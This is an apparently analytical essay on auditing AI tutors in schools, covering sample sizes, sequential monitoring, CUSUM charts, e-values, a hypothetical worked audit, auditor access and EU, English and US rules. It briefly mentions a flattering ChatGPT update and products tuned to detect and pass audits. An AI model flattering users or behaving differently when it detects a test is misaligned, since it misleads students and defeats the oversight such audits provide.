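Khan Academy's experience shows why the margin matters. When it moved Khanmigo's practice tutor from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, it ran what Udeshi and colleagues call a "do no harm" test: it would adopt the new model if it matched the old one. The new model gave away answers 97% less often, and Udeshi and colleagues reported no significant change in next-item correctness. But they don't say how large a fall they would have tolerated. In their other experiments, next-item correctness had a margin of error of roughly 2.5% to 3.8%, so a test of similar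 size could easily miss a 2% fall.

The same caution applies to claims that two tutors are equivalent. *StudentBench*, for example, describes the gains from AI and human tutoring as equivalent in its title. Equivalence means only that the difference falls within limits the researchers chose, and limits suitable for comparing tutors may be much too wide for detecting harm.

Khanmigo's estimated gain over a school year is only 0.06 to 0.08 SD, so an audit with a margin of 0.10 SD could miss harm larger than the benefit schools hope for. A margin of 0.05 SD is below that gain, although a loss of that size is small. It would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 48th percentile, or lower a score by 0.75 marks on an exam with an SD of 15. Schools can't determine the right margin from statistics alone. A school might accept a wider one for a tutor that saves teachers many hours,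 as long as it chooses the margin before seeing any results.

### How many classes an audit needs

Students in the same class share a teacher, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. When auditors assign whole classes, they therefore learn less from 25 classmates than from 25 unrelated students. If half the classes get the tutor, the smallest effect an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is

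smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(4 ÷ J) × (B + W ÷ n)]

J is the number of classes and n is the number of students in each. B is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, and W is the share within them. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection (called 80% power).

With 25 students in each class and 10% of the variation between classes, B + W ÷ n is 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 25, or 0.136. Detecting a loss of 0.05 SD then takes

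J = 4 × 2.8² × 0.136 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,700 classes

That is more than 42,000 students. Bigger classes would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between classes. Adjusting for earlier test scores would help much more. If they explain 80% of the variation between classes and 50% of the variation within them, B falls to 0.02 and W to 0.45, and the audit needs about 480 classes, or 12,000 students. An audit of that size would also have an 80% chance of passing a tutor that has no effect.

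| Classes in the audit | Smallest detectable effect without earlier scores | With earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 SD | 0.24 SD |
| 100 | 0.21 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 480 | 0.09 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 1,700 | 0.05 SD | 0.03 SD |

A secondary school with 20 classes could miss a loss of 0.20 SD, the size found in the better-designed American fraction experiment. Even the Khanmigo trial, which Oreopoulos and Low believe is the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools, had a standard error of 0.035 SD for the effect over a school year, so it could reliably detect only yearly effects of about 0.10 SD or more. A single school can watch its logs and give unaided tests, but it can't establish by itself that a tutor is safe.

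Schools can run a comparison together if they use the same tests, tutor version and plan. Twenty-four schools with 20 classes each would be enough. The Medly study by Harrison and colleagues shows how this might work. It combined 39 trials run by teachers on an online platform that assigned the students and handled the analysis. Harrison and colleagues propose repeating such trials as a tutor changes and treating each result as provisional, to be tested and added to by later trials.

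Students who miss the final test can seriously bias this approach. Only 644 of the 929 students who started the Medly study took the final test, and the comparison group lost 33.2% of its students while the Medly group lost 27.7%. If the comparison group's extra missing students would have scored one SD below average, their absence would raise that group's average by about 0.08 SD, which is more than the harm margin. Pooling more schools would not fix this bias. Auditors need to give the final test during normal lesson time and follow up with absent students.

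Auditors can reduce the number of students needed by assigning versions to individual students instead of classes. This would take about 5,600 students, given the same earlier scores and provided that classmates with different versions don't influence one another. Auditors can also withhold the tutor from fewer classes if more classes take part. Withholding it from only 10% of classes would require about 1,300 classes in total, of which 130 would go without it.

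### Checking results more than once

Auditors will want to check results as they arrive, since waiting until the end could leave students with a harmful tutor for months. But each additional check raises the chance of a misleading result. If an auditor checks five times and uses the usual 5% significance level each time, a tutor with no effect has about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. About half of these results would be false alarms of harm, and the rest would wrongly suggest a benefit.

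Group-sequential limits keep repeated checks from raising the overall chance of a false alarm by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. The widely used O'Brien-Fleming limits hold that chance at 5%. The table applies them to an audit of 480 classes whose results arrive in five equal batches.

| Look | Classes so far | Standard errors from zero required | Loss required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4.56 | 0.18 SD |
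| 2 | 192 | 3.23 | 0.09 SD |
| 3 | 288 | 2.63 | 0.06 SD |
| 4 | 384 | 2.28 | 0.05 SD |
| 5 | 480 | 2.04 | 0.04 SD |

An early look can therefore trigger an alarm for a disastrous effect but not for a small difference. With this protection, the audit needs only about 3% more classes to keep its 80% power. Auditors have to plan the looks in advance, so the method suits a test with fixed dates.

Chat logs arrive every week, so a cumulative-sum chart suits them better. The chart adds up small deviations that would look unimportant separately. Suppose a tutor normally gives away the answer in 5% of replies, with a week-to-week standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each week the auditor subtracts 6 from the latest percentage and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes 8.

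| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave the answer away (%) | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 6, even though no single week is more than two standard deviations (SDs) above normal. If the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 normal weeks and catch a lasting rise of one SD in about eight weeks. Auditors should chart the difference between the new and old versions wherever both are in use, so that school holidays don't mislead them.

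E-values let auditors check the results whenever they like. An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet against the claim that the tutor is harmless. Suppose auditors match pairs of similar classes and toss a coin to decide which class in each pair gets the new version. They start with £1 and multiply their money by 1.2 whenever the class with the new version scores lower, and by 0.8 whenever it scores higher. If the version makes no difference, both outcomes are equally likely and the auditors can't expect to gain. In that case, the chance that they ever reach £20 is at most one in 20, however often they check.

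If the class with the new version scores lower in 30 of the first 40 pairs, the e-value is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 25, and the auditors can raise the alarm. They can also multiply e-values from separate groups of schools, so a 5 from one district and a 4 from another make 20. This helps when schools join and finish at different times. However, an audit using e-values usually needs more classes than one with a fixed plan.

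### Students the average leaves out

Checking many groups of students raises the risk of false alarms, just as checking many times does. With five groups and five looks, a harmless tutor has 25 chances to look harmful. Auditors should name a few groups in advance, such as students who start behind and those still learning the language of instruction, and divide a fixed risk of false alarms among them. If the audit allows a 2.5% risk across five groups, each gets 0.5% to cover all its looks. With e-values, the auditor can raise the alarm threshold for each of five groups from 20 to 100.

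Stricter limits make harm to a small group even harder to detect. Harrison and colleagues found no clear sign that Medly's benefit differed for disadvantaged pupils, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.25 marks less to 3.39 marks more than other pupils gained. The average gain was 2.56 marks, so disadvantaged pupils might have gained almost nothing. An audit should report such a result as inconclusive. If a group's scores look worrying but don't cross the limit, auditors should test new students from that group, because the data that raised the concern can't also confirm it.

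### A worked audit

The following scheme is a proposal that combines methods tested in other settings. Medical trials use group-sequential limits, factories use cumulative-sum charts, and Khan Academy already assigns versions of its tutor at random. The scheme also uses e-values, which are newer. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to audit an AI tutor, so the first schools to try it will probably run into problems.

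Suppose a vendor puts a new model into its mathematics tutor. Auditors register a plan with a harm margin of 0.05 SD and recruit 480 classes in 24 schools. They randomly assign half the classes to the new version, and the rest keep the old one. The classes start the same unit in five batches, three weeks apart, and every student takes an unaided test before the unit and a month after it. The limits for the main comparison leave a 2.5% chance of falsely finding harm, and the auditors reserve another 2.5% for five groups of students, so the total chance of a false finding is at most 5%.

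In week 6, the cumulative-sum chart triggers an alarm because the new version is giving away more answers. The auditors read a sample of conversations and find that the tutor writes out the full solution whenever a student says "I'm stuck" twice. They ask the vendor to explain the change and to stop releasing the version to more schools. They don't call the change harmful yet, because students sometimes learn more from a full explanation than from hints.

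The first batch of delayed tests shows a loss of 0.09 SD, well below the 0.18 SD needed to raise an alarm at that point. With two batches, the estimated loss is 0.08 SD, just below the limit of 0.09 SD. With three, it is 0.07 SD, above the limit of 0.06 SD, so the auditors raise the alarm. This estimate is probably somewhat too high because they stopped when the loss crossed a limit.

Before acting, the auditors check the fidelity record. Enough students in both groups used the tutor regularly to account for the loss. Classes that hardly used it show no loss, the two groups' teachers had similar class results last year, and both groups used other chatbots about equally often. The auditors therefore recommend that every class go back to the old version. If the vendor corrects the fault, the corrected tutor is a new version and needs its own comparison.

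The alarm could still be false. Suppose one new version in ten is harmful, and the audit has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 100 new versions, it would flag, on average, 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 4.5 of the 90 harmless ones, so 64% of alarms would be true. If only one version in 50 were harmful, about 25% of alarms would be true. With one in ten harmful, a second alarm from an equally good audit of new classes would raise the probability of real harm from 64% to about 97%.

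The response should therefore depend on what a mistake would cost.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Warning from the logs | Read conversations and stop new schools from getting the version |
| Inconclusive result on the delayed test | Add classes, and don't describe the version as safe |
| Alarm on the delayed test that fits the fidelity record | Return to the old version |
| Second alarm in new classes | Tell every school using the version and withdraw it permanently |
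| Old version also does worse than a holdout group | Stop using the tutor until the vendor has fixed it |

Returning to an old version has little downside, so a 64% chance of harm is more than enough to justify it. Withdrawing the whole tutor could deprive students of real help, and publicly calling it harmful could ruin a small company, so both should normally wait for a second result. The exception is a loss of 0.18 SD or more, which would cross the limit at the first look. That is over three times the harm margin, and the school should switch the new version off the same day.

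## Who runs the audit, and with what access and authority

The auditors in that example could assign classes at random, read conversations, link them to test scores and have a faulty version withdrawn. Hardly any organisation can do all four, and the conversations are held by vendors while the scores are held by schools. Outside researchers have the least to lose by reporting harm, but they depend on vendors and schools for access.

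| Auditor | Data it can see | Incentives | Power to stop a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Every message, version and setting, but rarely unaided test scores | To sell the tutor, and to find faults before customers do | Complete and immediate |
| School district | Test scores and timetables, but often only summaries of the logs | To help students, and to defend a purchase it has already made | Within its own schools |
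| University | Whatever schools and vendors agree to share | To publish, and to stay on good terms with whoever supplies the data | Only over tools it runs itself |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever its contract gives it | To keep a reputation for accuracy, and to win the funder's next contract | None |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | To prevent scandals, and sometimes to promote AI | Potentially nationwide |

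Vendors can act fastest. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within days, faster than any regulator would have acted. Vendors should therefore run the weekly checks on logs, but they shouldn't make the final judgment on whether their own tutors harm students. Syed, who runs an education technology company, points out in *TEAS* (2026) that only the vendors themselves vouch for their disclosures, and that a widely used checklist gives schools questions to ask vendors but no way to verify the answers.

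England's government is leaving part of the evaluation of AI tutors to their vendors. It plans to pay up to eight suppliers £300,000 each to develop AI tutoring tools, and Government Technology's *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools* says the suppliers will report on the tools' impact at the end of the pilot. A company that hopes to sell its tutor to schools has a reason to choose measures that make it look good. Ministers also expect the tutoring trials to produce "robust evidence" on attainment, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2026), but whether they do will depend on who chooses the tests.

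School districts have the authority to restrict AI tools. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school students in September 2026, and that Los Angeles soon restricted AI for students of all ages. But Google said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine, and a district can't freely refuse a tutor if refusing means losing something else it relies on. When its moratorium ends, New York could also learn about the tools' effects by letting randomly chosen schools bring them back first.

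The University of Maryland was unusually candid about its own assistant's poor results and could delay the wider release itself. It could not have delayed the release of a tutor that a school district had bought.

Regulators can have conflicts of interest too. England's Department for Education is paying for AI tutors, has written the safety standards for them and plans to run the certification scheme. If it also judged their effects, it would have to publish any bad results about products it had funded. *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US education secretary has publicly backed AI in classrooms, although evidence that it works remains limited.

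### Two models of independent evaluation

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the English charity behind many of the large trials discussed earlier, has a developer deliver each programme and a separate evaluator assign the schools at random and analyse the results. The government gave the EEF a founding grant in 2011 and another £137 million in 2022, intended to last about a decade, so it doesn't depend on vendors or on each year's budget. The EEF also archives trial data so that researchers can link them to pupils' later exam results. For AI tutors, such an archive would help detect losses that take years to appear.

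The EEF's model has two weaknesses for this purpose. A trial often takes two or three years from recruitment to publication, and a tutor may change many times in that period. The EEF also has no power to make a vendor take part or to stop the sale of a harmful product.

The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US education department's research arm set up in 2002, reviews other people's studies. Its reviewers check, for instance, whether researchers kept students in their randomly assigned groups and how many students dropped out of each group. This makes it harder for vendors to pass off weak studies as strong ones, but the reviewers see only what the researchers reported.

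The clearinghouse is much worse off than the EEF. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled contracts for its work, and a month later it cut about 90% of the staff at the Education Department's research arm. That June the department told a court that it would restore a contract to run the website, but not one to produce new content. The old reviews are still useful for judging reading programmes, but they don't cover newly released tutors. Although the clearinghouse was independent of vendors, it depended on government funding. An endowment offers better protection, but the EEF will eventually need a government to renew its money.

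### The access an audit needs

To keep the fidelity record described earlier, auditors need the tutor's version history, the settings for each class and the logs. The version history should include changes made by the company that supplies the model.

Auditors also need to control the random assignment. They should draw the list of classes, and the vendor should load it unchanged, so that nobody can move a promising class into the tutor group. Finally, auditors need each student's before-and-after test scores to carry the same code as the usage records, so that the two can be linked.

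Vendors who want to keep their instructions secret could show them to auditors in confidence and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character is altered. Outsiders could then tell that the instructions had changed without being able to read them.

Privacy law gives auditors more access to student records than vendors sometimes suggest. In the United States, schools generally need a parent's written consent to share identifiable records. But federal law makes an exception for studies done on a school's behalf to improve teaching, if a written agreement limits how researchers use the data and requires them to destroy it afterwards. A mathematics audit can therefore often proceed without every family's consent.

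Auditing effects on values is harder because more legal restrictions apply. Under another US law, schools need a parent's consent before requiring a student to take a survey about political beliefs or religious practices if the Department of Education funds it. If the survey has other funding, schools must generally notify parents and let them opt their child out. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom treats political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs as especially sensitive, so researchers need explicit consent or a specific legal exception, such as the one for research with safeguards.

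Asking for consent can also weaken the audit. The worked audit needed about 480 classes of 25 students. If only half the families agreed, each class would contribute 12 or 13 students, and by the same formula the audit would need about 700 classes. The families who agree may also differ from those who refuse. Auditors should ask for consent before anyone knows which classes will get the tutor, because afterwards parents in the two groups may refuse for different reasons. A student should be able to decline a question about religion or politics even if a parent has agreed.

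Auditors can do most of this work without handing children's conversations to anyone new. One option is a secure data room, like the one where Britain's statistics office already holds linked pupil records. Approved researchers analyse the records, with names removed, on the office's computers, and staff check every result before it leaves. For an AI tutor, the school would give each student a random code. The school would send test scores and the vendor would send usage data under that code, and the data room would join the two without showing the vendor the scores.

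Conversations are hard to make anonymous because students mention their families, friends and teachers, so the transcripts could stay on the vendor's servers. The auditors would write a program that counts, say, how often the tutor gives away an answer, and test it on invented conversations. The vendor would then run the program on the real ones and return only totals for each class.

The auditors would have to check that the vendor had run the program honestly. They could enrol a fictional class, run the program on their own copy of its conversations and compare the result with the vendor's. If the program finds 40 giveaways in the auditors' copy and the vendor reports 25, something has gone wrong. This wouldn't catch a vendor that recognised the fictional class, so auditors should also inspect a small sample of real conversations under supervision.

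### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning. This probably covers a tutor that marks answers and then chooses the next lesson, but not a general chatbot that a student asks about homework, because the chatbot's developer didn't intend it to evaluate learning outcomes.

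The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the delayed fields. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy and security requirements. They will also need a post-market monitoring system to collect and analyse data on how the product performs throughout its life. Legislators did not delay the article on monitoring, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start with the other duties.

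Post-market monitoring is meant to show that a system still meets the Act's requirements, and none of those is that students learn. Providers must manage risks to fundamental rights, so a regulator could argue that a tutor that weakens reasoning threatens the right to education, but that argument is untested. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious harm to health, but a class that slowly falls 0.10 SD behind is unlikely to count. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025, but it requires significant harm, which a one-sided choice of history examples would seldom cause.

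England comes closer to requiring evidence of effects. In January, the Department for Education added sections on cognitive development and manipulation to its standards in *Generative AI* (2026). By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints, show a full solution only after the student makes a genuine attempt, and report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking. Developers should also have experts monitor the product's effects on children's development, and should publish an impact plan with outcome measures and review dates.

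That plan could be the basis of a proper audit, but the standards don't require a comparison group, a test taken without AI or publication of the results. A developer could choose a teacher survey as its outcome measure. The rules on behaviour can't replace evidence about outcomes either, because Cao and colleagues' trial suggests that a tutor could withhold answers, as the rules require, and teach less.

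The section on manipulation covers flattery, unjustified confidence, pressure to conform, and the use of guilt or fear. It would catch a tutor that praises every opinion, but would probably miss one that teaches nuclear power through selectively chosen true facts. English law separately requires schools, but not vendors, to give pupils a balanced presentation of political issues.

The standards are also guidance, not law. The education secretary said in January that they "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development" (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*), but they can't do that if developers choose to ignore them. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new sections.

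The planned certification scheme could put more pressure on companies to meet the standards. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government will run the scheme and may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. It will cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). But accreditation will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, so a product could be correctly certified without anyone having tested students.

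American states mainly regulate data and paperwork. New York restricts what vendors can do with student records and requires security terms in their contracts. California bars education services from selling students' data or using it for targeted advertising. Ohio required every public district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. None of these laws requires anyone to measure how an AI tutor affects students.

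| Rule | Status | Content, privacy and security | Effects on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk education systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Logs, oversight, accuracy, security | Performance monitoring, but no explicit duty to measure learning |
| England's product safety standards | Guidance | Filtering, privacy, security, limits on giving answers | Impact plan and expert monitoring, without a required method |
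| England's certification scheme | Proposed, may become compulsory | Safety requirements | No announced test of learning |
| New York, California and Ohio laws | Binding | Data protection or local AI policies | None |

Even independent auditors often examine a product's governance and compliance rather than its effects on students. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told the UK Parliament that schools adopt technology that people assume is safe, though no one has demonstrated it. Its own audits assess governance, legal compliance, cybersecurity, safeguarding, children's rights and risk management. These matter, but a tutor could pass on all of them and still leave students unable to factorise.

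Some governments are starting to fund the missing measurements. England has set aside up to £23 million to test AI and other products in schools, according to the Department for Education's *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, and Schools Week reported a £2.5 million fund to study whether pupils rely on AI to think for them. Singapore's education minister said in February 2026 that the ministry had no local data on whether AI erodes cognitive abilities but was studying its effects on learning. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), calls Singapore's safeguards sensible but says they describe "intentions rather than outcomes". By May, members of parliament were asking Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) which outcomes its study would measure and when it would publish them.

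### Microsoft's commitments and the UK minister's statement

On 2 December 2026 Microsoft published a guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools. In September it had reached an agreement with the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union, which had written ten principles that districts can add to their contracts. Keierleber reports that the principles ban using student data to train AI models, prohibit companion chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment, and require notice of a data breach within 72 hours. A district can end its contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks them. Anthropic has also adopted the principles.

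Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not address AI's effects on learning and well-being. That is too harsh on the privacy terms, which districts can enforce in court. But Clancy is right about learning, because none of the terms Keierleber describes requires Microsoft to find out what students can do without its tools. About two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts have shown interest.

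The contract is still a promising model because it gave districts legal remedies without new legislation. The union could add a clause that gives auditors the access listed above, lets them publish without the vendor's approval, and requires the vendor to restore the previous version after an alarm. A single district might struggle to get those terms from Microsoft, but a national union or a group of large districts would have a better chance.

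UK education minister Paul Waugh said AI chatbots should not be used in schools, as Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported on 17 November. He was answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm. Two weeks earlier, he had said the government was working on a code of practice for education products, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026).

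Taken literally, the November statement conflicts with the government's plan to put AI tutors in schools from 2027. Ministers could resolve this by distinguishing general chatbots from tutors made for teaching, but the department's standards put "personal tutors and chatbots" in the same category. The distinction would also predict harm poorly, because a few lines of instructions can turn one into the other. A rule based on measured effects would make more sense, though there is not yet enough evidence on most tutors for them to satisfy one.

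### Objections to auditing

Under England's standards, products should already record every prompt and reply and report each learner's use to teachers. Some parents will object that audits extend the surveillance of children, but an audit of mathematics adds little if it identifies students by code and reports only group results. The audit could still conflict with the standards, under which developers should collect only the minimum data on students' engagement and not use it for any other purpose. The government should list auditing as a permitted purpose and set a deadline for deleting the data, instead of leaving vendors to decide.

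The objection is stronger for values. A record of what a fourteen-year-old thinks about religion could do harm if it leaked, and students who know that someone is reading what they write may stop asking honest questions. Auditors should start with paired probes, which need no student data, and survey students only when the probes or the tutor's purpose give them a reason. Neither the school nor the vendor should receive an individual student's answers.

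Vendors will also turn a passed audit into an advertisement. A finding that any loss is probably smaller than 0.05 SD can easily become "proven safe" on a website. To limit this, the auditors could write the only sentence the vendor may quote, naming the tutor version, the students and the harm margin. Permission to quote it would expire when the version changed. A government certificate carries the same risk, since many parents will assume a certified tutor works. The certificate itself should state whether anyone has tested the tutor's effects on learning.

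A company can tune its product to the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions check. Such tuning would do less damage if students took the test later, without the tutor, on secret and unfamiliar questions, because teaching well may be the easiest way to raise those scores. The greater danger is that a vendor gives audited classes a better tutor than other classes. Auditors can guard against this by comparing the tutor's replies in audited classes with its replies in other schools, and by not telling the vendor which schools will take the tests.

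The hardest objection to answer is that a state that audits values may impose its own. A government could classify any shift away from its views as harm and any shift towards them as education. A democracy can adopt some safeguards: people who disagree with one another can write the questions, auditors can publish them, and the law can limit the regulator to making a vendor disclose a slant or treat both sides equally. No official should be able to order a tutor to move students' opinions back.

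These safeguards depend on courts and a press that the government doesn't control. In a country without them, a survey of students' beliefs could show a ministry how well its propaganda was working and endanger students who answered honestly. Auditors there should test the tutor from outside, without involving students.
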